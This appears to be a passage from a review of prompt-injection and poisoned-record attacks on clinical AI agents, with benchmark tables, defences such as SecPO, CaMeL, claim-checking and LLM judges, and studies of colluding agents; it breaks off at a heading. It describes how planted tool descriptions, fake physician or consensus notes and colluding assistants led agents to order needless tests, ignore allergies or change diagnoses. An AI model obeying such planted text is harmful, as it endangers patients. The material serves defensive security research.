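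*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) provides a closer test of clinical agents. It simulates workplaces in 14 fields, including medicine. The patients in its clinic come from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. A language model plays the patient, and the agent has 22 tools for questioning and examining the patient and ordering tests. The agent must make a diagnosis, plan treatment or prepare a bill.

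In 222 of the medical tasks, the user makes an honest request, but someone else has planted text to change what the agent does. Across the platform, the planted text can be in a tool's description, a skill (a file of instructions for a kind of task) or the environment (the data in the simulated systems, such as emails and records).

In one published case, the user asked the agent to diagnose a patient with rectal bleeding. The attacker had added a false hospital policy to the description of a tool for ordering tests. The policy required an expensive investigation for every diagnosis. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, ordered a simple examination that showed internal haemorrhoids, but it also ordered an unnecessary colonoscopy and an unnecessary MRI scan with contrast. Its diagnosis was correct, so a doctor who checked only the diagnosis would have found nothing wrong.

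An automated attacker wrote the planted text, testing each attack on an agent running GPT-5.1 and revising it up to ten times based on what had gone wrong. Chen and colleagues kept the attacks that worked and ran them unchanged on the other agents, using scripts to check whether the harmful action had taken place. The success rates are therefore higher than they would be for untested attacks, but an attacker who could practise on the hospital's own agent might do better. The attacks may also work better on models related to GPT-5.1, so comparisons between developers are rough.

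The table below gives the medical results. "Software" is the program that runs the agent's loop.

| Model | Software | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success, all risks | Ignored an allergy | Chose an expensive drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 57.8% | 16.6% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 91.0% | 19.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 69.3% | 22.9% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
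| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 86.1% | 37.5% | 10.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 66.3% | 47.2% | 30.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 68.4% | 48.2% | 18.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 81.9% | 49.1% | 43.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 66.4% | 51.7% | 66.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agents SDK | 35.8% | 62.1% | 70.0% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 91.0% | 65.9% | Not given | Not given |

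GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in the same software and completed the same share of ordinary tasks, but the attacks succeeded more than three times as often on DeepSeek. So an agent can get better at clinical work without getting easier to attack. A weak agent isn't safe either, because an attack may only require it to add an unnecessary test, which is much easier than making the right diagnosis. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, completed only about a third of its ordinary tasks but could still do what such an attack requires.

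Newer models from OpenAI also did better. In Chen and colleagues' figures, the attack success rate fell from 47.2 percent with GPT-5.4's predecessor to 37.5 percent with GPT-5.4, although they describe GPT-5.4 as less robust and conclude that medical security stayed largely unchanged between model generations. In OpenClaw, the rate fell from 48.2 percent with GPT-5.2 to 19.1 percent with GPT-5.5. Changing the software around GPT-5.2 made almost no difference in these medical tasks, although it had helped in other fields.

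The agents were worst at resisting small changes that a doctor might defend. When planted text pushed them towards a more expensive drug, most agents chose it in over three quarters of cases, whereas attacks that called for too many tests usually failed completely. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the agents chose the more expensive drug without planted text, so some of these choices may not be due to the attack.

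Allergies are a more serious problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate, but attacks designed to make it ignore an allergy succeeded 60 percent of the time. When a user simply told it to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, with no disguise, it did so in 66.7 percent of cases. The planted text hardly needed to mislead the model, which would often have followed the same instruction from anyone. Training it to recognise injections would leave that weakness in place. A hospital's order-checking software would catch the error, provided that nobody had falsified the allergy list. (There were only about 30 cases for each kind of harm, so small differences in the table mean little.)

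Attack success also varied by route. Across all 14 fields, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 83.3 percent of the time through skills and 63.4 percent through tool descriptions, but only 26.7 percent through the environment. An agent is supposed to follow tool descriptions, so it has little basis for flagging a false one. Companies that supply tools to hospitals are therefore an important risk, since one false policy could reach as many patients as an altered guideline.

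Agents may be more easily persuaded by text in an official file than by text on a web page. In the simulated law firm, the automated attacker put fake instructions from a senior partner into case notes and documents. When it could plant text only in the environment, it succeeded against the GPT-5.1 agent 64 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent in finance, where its text was in web pages. A patient's chart is more like a case file than a web page, so a note that appears to come from a consultant might well influence a clinical agent in a similar way, although the legal experiment doesn't measure how much.

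### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

One defence is to train the model on attacks. In October 2026, a different team, at UC Berkeley, described a training method that greatly reduced successful injections in general-purpose agents (Chen, Peng and colleagues, *SecPO*). The method improves on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model on pairs of answers to an input containing a planted instruction. In each pair, one answer does what the user asked and the other does what the attacker wanted, and the model learns to prefer the first.

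Meta-SecAlign's training also keeps the model close to its original, undefended version, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. But it makes this comparison on the poisoned inputs, which are exactly where the original model behaves badly. The ideal model would answer a poisoned input as though nobody had planted anything in it. On clean inputs, it would answer just as the original does. The ideal answer to a poisoned input is therefore the original model's answer to the clean one, which the researchers can calculate because they made the poisoned input from the clean one themselves. For each pair, SecPO minimises

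−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x_poisoned) / π₀(y₁ | x_clean)] − β log [π(y₂ | x_poisoned) / π₀(y₂ | x_clean)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives it. The answer y₁ follows the user and y₂ follows the attacker. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how much weight differences from the original model get. Meta-SecAlign's formula is the same except that it has x_poisoned in all four places.

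Suppose the original model favours the attacker's answer by 100 to 1 on the poisoned input and the user's answer by 100 to 1 on the clean one. During training, the new model becomes equally likely to give either answer on the poisoned input. The pressure to improve then weakens under Meta-SecAlign, which rates the new model as 100 times better than the original, but stays strong under SecPO, which rates it as still 100 times worse than it should be. SecPO therefore puts the most weight on the attacks that swayed the original model most.

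The other change is adversarial training. Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple attacks with a fixed form. The SecPO team used another model to search for stronger attacks, trying up to 240 candidates for each example, and trained Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on those. On AgentDojo, a common test of general-purpose agents, an attacker with 800 attempts at each task succeeded 8.8 percent of the time against the SecPO model, compared with 78.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign. By the team's measurements, the SecPO model is about as secure as GPT-5.5 and does about as well on ordinary tasks as it did before training.

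The overall attack success rate on DTap's benchmark was 7.6 percent. This is encouraging because the attacks are varied and fairly realistic, but the rate in medicine can be much higher than the overall rate. For example, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in DTap succeeded 25.2 percent of the time across all fields and 51.7 percent of the time in the simulated clinic.

The method also depends on the software labeling which parts of the model's input to trust. That is easy for a web page but harder for a tool's description, which the agent needs to follow to use the tool properly. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the agent must decide what to trust, or where it should follow instructions in the data because they serve the user's request. Clinical documents often contain such instructions. The method also isn't designed to catch planted falsehoods such as the withdrawn penicillin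 allergy.

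## Teams of medical agents that share a poisoned source

Some experimental medical systems give each case to several agents, which discuss it or vote before they answer. The agents usually play different specialists, in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. That can work when one agent misreads an accurate record, but if someone has tampered with the record, all the agents read the same false text.

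### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose a false statement misleads each of five agents with probability 0.3, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if the statement misleads at least three of them:

P(at least 3 of 5) = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

If a poisoned statement misleads each of five agents independently 30 percent of the time, a majority vote lowers the risk of a wrong answer from 30 to about 16 percent. But if the statement always misleads either all five agents or none, the majority is wrong 30 percent of the time, the same as a single agent.

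Most real teams probably fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, the agents all succeed or fail together in a share ρ of cases and err independently in the rest. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then ρ, and the majority is wrong with probability

0.30ρ + 0.163(1 − ρ)

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a study of reasoning problems outside medicine, gives average error correlations of 0.68 when one model answers repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. At these correlations, the majority is wrong about 26, 23 and 23 percent of the time, respectively. Mixing model families therefore brings only about half the benefit of independent errors. These correlations describe ordinary mistakes. A planted passage arguing for one wrong answer would probably raise them.

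Better models may not help much either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

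In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models 169 radiology questions, first without help and then with the same report drawn from a curated reference. Nobody had poisoned the report, and it mostly helped. The average share of models with the right answer rose from 74 to 81 percent, and the median share that chose the most popular answer rose from 85 to 97 percent. On 11 questions, though, the models agreed more strongly on a wrong answer. A poisoned report could also strengthen agreement on a wrong answer, which would undermine Abtahi and colleagues' proposal to monitor disagreement.

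### One misleading passage in the record

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested two designs for teams of medical agents against planted text. MDAgents rates the complexity of each case, then assigns the case to a single clinician agent or to one or more teams. In MedAgents, a group of specialist agents discusses each case until they agree. The study also tested a single model for comparison.

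The researchers used 591 exam questions from MedQA and added one passage to each patient's record, arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They wrote eight versions of the passage. Two were direct orders to give that answer, and six used persuasion, such as citing an invented study. The targeted attack success rate is the share of questions on which a system switched to the attacker's answer, counting only those it got right without an attack.

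| System | Attack success, no defence | With PromptArmor | With the new defence | Accuracy on clean records, before and after the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 90.9%, 90.5% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 89.3%, 89.0% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 90.4%, 90.0% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% | 83.2%, 82.9% |
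| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% | 81.4%, 81.2% |

MedAgents gave some protection. MDAgents gave almost none with Qwen and made matters worse with Llama. The share of records in which most agents in its Llama teams agreed on a wrong answer rose from about one in five without an attack to almost two thirds with an attack.

One persuasive passage, which led smoothly from the case to the wrong answer, misled the single Llama model 27.4 percent of the time and MDAgents 49.9 percent of the time. By the formula above, a vote among five independent agents would have lowered the rate to about 13 percent. Agents that always failed together would have been misled as often as one agent, so correlated errors can't fully explain the increase. Something about the way the team worked seems to have made it easier to mislead. Agents that would have rejected the passage on their own may have given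 way to the others during the discussion, but Sakib and colleagues did not test this.

An audit of medical teams that were not under attack makes this explanation plausible. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases across six team designs. In 98.42 percent of cases, agents repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of going back to the source. The final answer leaned too heavily on an agent's assigned role in 28.76 percent of cases, and a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority in 5.11 percent. (A language model did the auditing. When doctors checked 400 of its verdicts, it had raised 48 false alarms and missed six failures, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.)

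Existing defences worked well against passages that contained commands, but much less well against a note that attributed the wrong answer to expert consensus. With the best defence in place, the note still succeeded against MDAgents in 31 percent of cases with Qwen and 44 percent with Llama. Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence that SecPO improves on, lowered the overall attack success rate for MDAgents with Llama only from 60.9 to 54.7 percent, while accuracy on clean records fell from 81.4 to 61.9 percent.

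### Checking judgments against findings

After a system had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported that passage. The answer was no in 84 to 89 percent of cases. Their defence runs this check after the system gives its first answer.

In one example, a newborn has been exposed to HIV. MDAgents recommends zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After someone adds a note citing expert consensus, it recommends reassurance and follow-up instead.

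The defence starts with a labeller, a small model that sorts the record's sentences into observations and interpretations. Observations include symptoms, examination findings and test results. Interpretations include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions, so the planted note counts as one. A second model, the screener, checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands. The planted note supports reassurance, so this case goes to the checker.

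The checker judges each interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer. It accepts a true statement that a detectable viral load puts the newborn at high risk and rejects the note. The software deletes the note, and MDAgents answers again, this time recommending zidovudine.

The labeller keeps the planted text out of the evidence. When the researchers removed the labeller, the checker judged the note against a record that included the note itself, and the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 33 to 40 percent of cases, up from 10 percent.

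Most of the remaining failures happen at the checker. Among records where the system had followed the planted text, the labeller classed that text correctly 97 percent of the time, the screener passed on 96 percent of those records, and the checker rejected the text in 87 percent of the ones it received. Multiplying these rates shows that the defence catches about 81 percent of the records where the system followed the planted text. An attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 54 to 84 percent without the defence.

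The defence was also less effective with free-text answers. On the poisoned documents from the MPIB benchmark, MDAgents with Qwen gave 154 potentially harmful answers out of 582 without the defence and 82 with it.

The defence lowered accuracy on clean records by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the loss would probably be larger in a hospital. The defence intervened in only about 1 percent of clean exam records, whereas a real chart is full of other clinicians' judgments that it might delete. When Sakib and colleagues added a true note in favour of the right answer, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89 to 98 percent, and the defence reduced it to 93 percent. On the hardest questions, true notes raised accuracy from 37 to 83 percent, but only to 52 percent with the defence. The checker keeps a note only if it can confirm it, so it tends to delete good advice on questions the model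 can't answer by itself, which are the cases where a hospital would most want its agents to read the specialist's opinion.

(The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records at public prices. That is for records as short as an exam question, and the labeller makes one call per sentence, so long charts would cost more.)

The defence also assumes that the observations are true. Its labeller is instructed to treat reported test results as observations, so it would probably do the same with the false statement that testing had ruled out a patient's penicillin allergy. The checker would then use that statement as evidence in favour of penicillin.

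### Colluding assistants

In the experiments so far, the attacker controlled only the text. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) gave the attacker control of some of the agents. A doctor agent had to recommend a treatment after hearing from assistant agents, which all had instructions to promote the same wrong treatment. In a published example, four assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure, and the doctor agent prescribed it.

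The researchers built three kinds of doctor agent. One followed a fixed rule to go along with the assistants whenever more than three agreed, one was told to respect the majority, and one was neutral. In single-question trials, the first two resisted two colluding assistants but gave way to four or six, and no trial had three. The neutral doctor failed even with two. On a set of 50 questions with four colluding assistants, the attack success rate was 100 percent for the rule-following doctor and 98 percent for each of the others.

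The 100 percent result follows from the rule, since the four assistants always agreed and the doctor always had to obey them. Oddly, the neutral doctor did worse against two assistants than a doctor told to respect the majority, and the scoring may explain why. Bashir and colleagues counted any difference from the reference answer as a successful attack, including a different dose of the right drug, and they report that the neutral doctor often made dosing errors. They don't report how often it matched the reference answer with no assistants present, so the study can't show how many of its failures the collusion caused or how much the instruction to follow the majority mattered.

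The researchers conclude that coordinated wrong advice from several assistants is more dangerous than scattered wrong advice. This is plausible, but the published trials had no condition in which the assistants gave different wrong answers.

Adding a verifier agent, which checked the prescription against guidelines, lowered attack success from 98 percent to zero. But the verifier used the same reference answers as the researchers' scoring, so a perfect result was almost guaranteed. A hospital's verifier would have guidelines but no answer key for the patient. If it enforced a general guideline without reading the chart, it could restore a pregnant woman's prescription to lisinopril, the reference drug in the blood-pressure example, which she should not take. The experiment still supports giving the last check to something that doesn't take advice from the assistants.

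A single malicious agent does less damage. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) put one into teams of five, had the teams respond to harmful medical requests, and used another model to score the safety of the responses. Scores fell by less than 3 percent in a decentralised team and by about 9 percent in a team where all agents shared a pool of messages. Adding agents to the shared-pool team reduced the loss, but in some teams more discussion increased it. Where a leader made the final decision, the loss grew from 6.0 percent after one round to 17.2 percent after three.

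Their defence is an enforcement agent that gives team members a questionnaire adapted from human personality tests, watches those with suspicious scores and cuts off any that misbehave. This agent brought safety scores back to within 3 percent of normal. An attacker could probably get around the questionnaire by instructing the malicious agent to give innocent answers. Cutting off members also doesn't protect against a poisoned record, because every member may be working as intended.

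A person can also introduce wrong input into a discussion. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) reports that correct interventions made teams more accurate, while incorrect or biased ones increased diagnostic drift and disagreement.

### Which attack is easier in a hospital

Poisoning a shared source is much easier than making several assistants collude. An attacker may need only a patient account or a login at another clinic, and one false entry can reach the whole team. To make the assistants collude, the attacker has to change their instructions, their models or the messages between them. The assistants usually run on the same system as the doctor agent, so someone with that much access could probably change the doctor agent directly. The exception is a team that includes agents from outside companies, where one compromised vendor might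 control one or two members.

A poisoned source can put the same pressure on a doctor agent as colluding assistants do. If four assistants read a forged guideline and all recommend its drug, the doctor agent receives unanimous advice, as in the experiment by Bashir and colleagues, but here nobody has tampered with the assistants.

Copying between clinical notes worsens the risk from a shared poisoned source. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1 percent of the words in 104 million clinical notes repeated earlier documentation, and about half of the repeated text was first written by someone other than the note's author. A false statement from one forged entry may therefore appear in several clinicians' notes by the time a team of agents opens the chart. Agents that read different notes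 could then seem to confirm one another when they are all repeating that entry.

Looking for evidence against a unanimous answer helps a little. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled one model eight times per question, without an attacker. The model gave eight identical answers on 59 percent of MedQA questions, and 13.4 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. When the researchers retrieved opposing evidence and asked again, the model changed 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. A changed answer is a reasonable cue to ask a clinician, but this check would miss most of the wrong answers.

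A hospital would probably gain more by giving the agents different sources than by giving them different specialties. One agent could read the outside discharge summary while another read only original test results and pharmacy records. Software could then compare their conclusions before either agent saw the other's. In the penicillin case, the second agent would find no test that ruled out the allergy. None of these studies tried this arrangement, and it would work only if the attacker couldn't write to both sources.

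## A report-writing application attacked before and after redesign

Splitting work between agents also lets developers limit what each agent can see and do. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested how much this helps by attacking an application that writes hospital reports, redesigning it and attacking it again. The redesign stopped nearly all attacks with effects outside the application's task, such as disclosing another patient's data. Attacks that tried to change the diagnosis in the report still succeeded 40 percent of the time.

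### The application before and after

The application takes the details of a patient's visit or hospital stay and produces a PDF report. In a Covid-19 case, the report also states whether the patient has the disease and how likely that is. For evidence, the application uses Covid-Net, an image-recognition network that makes a prediction from the patient's chest X-ray, and a search tool that finds similar X-rays with known diagnoses. The patients in the test were fictional, and the X-rays came from a public dataset.

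In the original version, one agent had access to every tool and all the data. The application assembled the agent's prompt from copies of records held on the user's device, where a logged-in user could alter them with software that intercepts web requests. All requests also shared one conversation, so an injection in one user's request could reveal another patient's report.

The redesign divides the work among four agents and adds three controls.

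| Component | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Router agent | Decides which agents and tools the report needs | Sees no patient data |
| Patient Search agent | Finds the patient's records and passes on the fields that other agents need | Can call only the tools on its list |
| Similar X-ray agent | Runs Covid-Net and the X-ray search | Sees no demographic data |
| Document Generation agent | Writes the report | Can call only the tools on its list |
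| Tool policy | Blocks and logs any tool call that is not on an agent's list | Doesn't check what a permitted tool does |
| Screening | Scores the request and the encounter's text for signs of injection | Doesn't cover the X-ray records that the search returns |
| Response analysis | Checks an agent's output for unauthorised tool calls before passing it on | Kept no log of its decisions |

The server now builds every prompt, so users can't edit one before it reaches the model. Each agent handles a single call and keeps no history, which removes the kind of memory that attackers poisoned in EHRAgent.

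The screening step calculates a risk score:

risk = min(1, 0.65 × S + 0.35 × A + L)

S is the text's highest similarity to any of 55 known injection phrases, A measures how far the text is from typical harmless requests, and L adds up to 0.6 for suspicious keywords. The application rejects text with a total score of 0.70 or more and logs text scoring between 0.40 and 0.70 as suspicious. A planted sentence that reads like a doctor's note has little in common with the known phrases and may contain no suspicious keywords. If it scored 0.4 on S and 0.3 on A, its total would be 0.365, and the application wouldn't log it.

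### Five hundred attacks

Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes: the attacker could write in the encounter's free-text fields, for example with a staff account; add text to the records that the X-ray search returns; or alter the requests sent from the user's device. Each attack ran once on each of five small models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

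There were 300 trials against the original version and 200 against the redesign, which prevents altered requests from reaching the prompt. Altered requests succeeded 59 percent of the time against the original. They exploited an ordinary web-security flaw, present in any application that trusts data from the user's device, whether or not it uses a language model.

The attack success rate fell from 31 to 10 percent for poisoned X-ray records and from 42 to 25 percent for poisoned encounter fields. Both drops are too large to attribute to chance, but the figures for single models are rough because each model faced only 20 attacks on each route. With that sample, a measured rate of 20 percent is compatible with a true rate from 8 to 42 percent.

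The redesign also made the reports more accurate, although security measures often make software less useful. In 800 runs without attacks, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5 to 86.5 percent. To count as accurate, a run had to call the right tools, fill in every required field, invent nothing and represent the Covid-19 results correctly. Part of the gain came from a drop in crashes, from 24 of 400 runs in the original version to seven in the redesign. Among the runs that finished, accuracy rose from about 77 to 88 percent. But the median report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer in the redesign, depending on the model and type of report.

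### Which attacks still worked

Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. Kearns grouped the attacks on the two remaining routes by goal:

| Goal of the attack | Trials per version | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through X-ray records | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the diagnosis, through encounter fields | 30 | 23 | 22 |
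| Disclose patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Successful attacks on the diagnosis therefore fell from 47 to 32 out of 80, and all other successful attacks fell from 26 to 3 out of 120. The totals, 73 and 35 out of 200, match the overall success rates.

The redesign did little to stop attacks on the diagnosis through encounter fields, which the overall rates don't show. There were 17 fewer successful attacks by that route, and 16 of them had goals other than the diagnosis. If Kearns had tested only attacks on the diagnosis, the success rate through encounter fields would have fallen only from 77 to 73 percent. The 25 percent figure therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind were in the test.

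Attacks on the diagnosis through X-ray records fell much further, from 48 to 20 percent. Kearns suggests this is because the Similar X-ray agent passes on its findings in a structured form, while free-text fields go straight to the agent that writes the report. That seems likely, but the application didn't log how each agent handled the retrieved text.

The most persistent attacks appeared to come from a legitimate clinical authority. Two planted notes, written as a physician's instructions about the probability of Covid-19, succeeded on all five models in both versions of the application. They account for ten of the 22 successful attacks that targeted the diagnosis through encounter fields. A retrieved note about a supposed radiology correction succeeded on four of the five models after the redesign.

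Kearns grouped the attacks after seeing the results, and one classification is debatable. Kearns counts replacing the report's content as an out-of-task attack, but it arguably corrupts the task itself. If those trials are counted as in-task, successful in-task attacks fall from 57 to 32 of 105 after the redesign, and successful out-of-task attacks fall from 16 to 3 of 95. The redesign then looks somewhat better against in-task attacks, but the contrast between the two groups remains.

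One person wrote the attacks, the screening rules and the scoring, and knew which version of the application each result came from. Each attack ran once per model, so chance may explain the five trials in which an attack succeeded only after the redesign. Larger models might behave differently, and nobody tested attacks adapted to the new defences. It is also unclear which controls produced the improvement. The redesign stopped attacks in 43 trials where they had succeeded before. Screening accounts for at most six of these and the tool policy for another six. The other 31 could be due to the remaining controls, the division of work or the models themselves.

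### Why limited permissions don't protect the diagnosis

Least privilege is the rule that each user or program should have only the access its job requires. It limits what happens when a model attempts something harmful, but it doesn't make the model harder to mislead. In six of the seven tool-misuse trials that the redesign stopped, the model still tried to make the planted call and the policy blocked it. Training against injection, as in SecPO, is meant to change what the model attempts.

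An attack that needs another patient's record or a forbidden tool fails when the agent can't access it. An attack on the diagnosis needs only the agent's ability to write a diagnosis, and removing that ability would also stop the agent from doing its job. The three disclosures that still worked revealed things such as the system prompt and the tool list. They also relied on things the agent needs, which are its instructions and the ability to write text.

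Least privilege doesn't explain why the attacks meant to replace the report's content also failed, since the agent still had permission to write a report. Screening stopped up to six of those ten trials because the planted text used obvious injection phrases.

Kearns proposes having ordinary software, rather than the model, set the Covid-19 values in the report. The software would copy Covid-Net's result into the finished report, overwriting whatever the model wrote, and flag any sentence that contradicted it. This extends least privilege from tools to parts of the report. Kearns hasn't tested the proposal, but it should stop planted text from changing a number that another program has already calculated.

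It would be less reliable for the diagnoses of similar X-rays, because those come from the same knowledge base as the poisoned records, where an attacker who can add a note may also be able to change a diagnosis. It also wouldn't work for much of medicine. For example, no program can calculate whether a patient's penicillin allergy is real, so an agent that reconciles medications has to rely on what people have written.

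### Separating control from data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), keeps untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. As *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a model first turns the user's request into a program of steps, before anything untrusted comes in. When the program needs to process untrusted text, it calls another model, which has no tools, and handles its answer as a value. CaMeL also tracks where each value may go, so it can block unauthorised transfers.

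Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and sends the result to the boss's address. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's contents, but it can't add a recipient or a new step.

The false statement that the penicillin allergy had been withdrawn would get through in the same way. The program would read the outside discharge summary, extract the allergy information, compare it with the hospital's list and draft a new list. Every step would run as planned, with the false statement passed along as a value. According to Kearns, CaMeL solved most tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, but the proof covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, not whether the data is true.

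Later work on agent security recognises this gap. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still send money to an account number the attacker supplied, without reading any malicious instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as a major open problem, but says this is unlikely to be enough because false data can still end up in a tool call. In a clinical agent, that false data could be a drug dose.

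It is also hard to set a program's steps in advance for clinical work, because a doctor often chooses the next test based on the result of the last one. The program could include branches, such as ordering a different antibiotic if the patient has an allergy, but then a false value would determine which branch it took.

CaMeL's tracking could still let a hospital apply some rules only to values from outside letters, such as requiring a test result before removing an allergy from a chart. The hospital would have to write these rules and limit them to a few dangerous changes, because so much of a chart comes from free text that a general rule would delay almost everything.

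In both medical examples that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through, the attacker is the person using the chatbot, so neither example addresses poisoned records. The first chatbot answers questions from drug leaflets, which they assume are trustworthy because the industry is heavily regulated. The second passes a patient's symptoms to a database or a doctor, and they assume both are trustworthy too. They suggest putting the symptoms into fixed fields with no open-ended text, which leaves no room for a planted command, though a patient could still enter a false symptom.

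### Locking down the computers that agents run on

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a zero-trust design for nine agents at a health-care technology company. Zero trust means that a program gets no special trust for already being inside the company's network. The design has four layers:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the rest of the computer, so a hijacked agent can't read other agents' files.
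- A separate program holds the passwords and keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees them.
- Network rules let each agent contact only approved addresses.
- Software labels every message with its real sender and marks outside text as untrusted, and the model has instructions not to obey such text.

Maiti calls the last layer the most brittle, because it works only if the model follows those instructions. The other three would still work even if an attacker had full control of the model's output. They would protect well against data theft and damage to systems, but not in the penicillin case, because the agent could propose the wrong antibiotic without a new key, file or address.

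The evidence for the design is thin. Maiti reports no attack success rates and matches the four layers to 11 case studies from another team's tests of agents. Maiti counts nine of these as directly mitigated, but the paper's table supports only eight, since one of the other three describes helpful behaviour that needs no defence. The abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but a later section calls the full design a "migration target". The abstract also cites results from 90 days, but the dated events run only from 3 February to 11 March 2026. The approved addresses suggest that the agents did software development, operations and security auditing, not patient care.

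An agent that audited the existing machines found 12 exposed keys in one agent's settings file and two machines that let any program on them read the agent's stored credentials. It fixed the serious problems the same day. However, the auditing agent has access to all nine machines, which makes it the most valuable target, as Maiti acknowledges.

### Using another model to check proposed orders

If an agent's job requires permission to place drug orders, something else has to check whether each order is right. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests whether other language models can do this. It uses MedAgentBench, which contains 300 tasks written by physicians and a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patients. The system acknowledges orders without saving them, so the judges reviewed proposed orders.

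Ghafouri added 15 medication tasks, had two agents attempt all 315, and kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Scripted runs filled the gaps, making 193 correct runs in all. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies of them, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models judged the correct and faulty runs separately. The main measure is

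Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge that flags everything catches every error but gets a Δ of zero. The table gives averages for the six judges when they were told to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
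| Answer and tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges were useful only when they could compare the agent's actions with the record. Access to the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at detecting values the agent had misreported, perhaps because the explanation sounded convincing. Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size missed none.

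A majority of the judges caught 87 percent of the errors, and adding the rule-based checker raised this to 97 percent. The checker caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong clinical codes, all of which the judges caught. Ghafouri's figures for each type imply that the errors missed by both were all misreported values, about a dozen of the 60 misreported values in the test.

Misreported values also most closely resemble the attacks that survived Kearns's redesign, in which planted text could make the report disagree with Covid-Net. A majority of the judges caught only 35 percent of such errors, while the checker caught 70 percent. In nine of 40 missed cases that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge detected that the value contradicted the record but still classified the run as safe. These results support Kearns's proposal to have ordinary software compare the numbers.

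False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital than the 97 percent figure suggests. If one run in 100 contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. The study also can't show how often the checker raises false alarms, because Ghafouri used the checker to choose the correct runs.

More importantly, the agent made those errors while working from an accurate record. If someone has falsified the record, an agent that follows it will look correct to a judge that compares the agent's actions with the record. A judge could catch a planted command that made the agent order ten times the recorded dose, but it would probably approve the penicillin order because, according to the chart, testing ruled out the allergy. The planted text might also mislead the judge, which has to read it.

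### What a human signature adds

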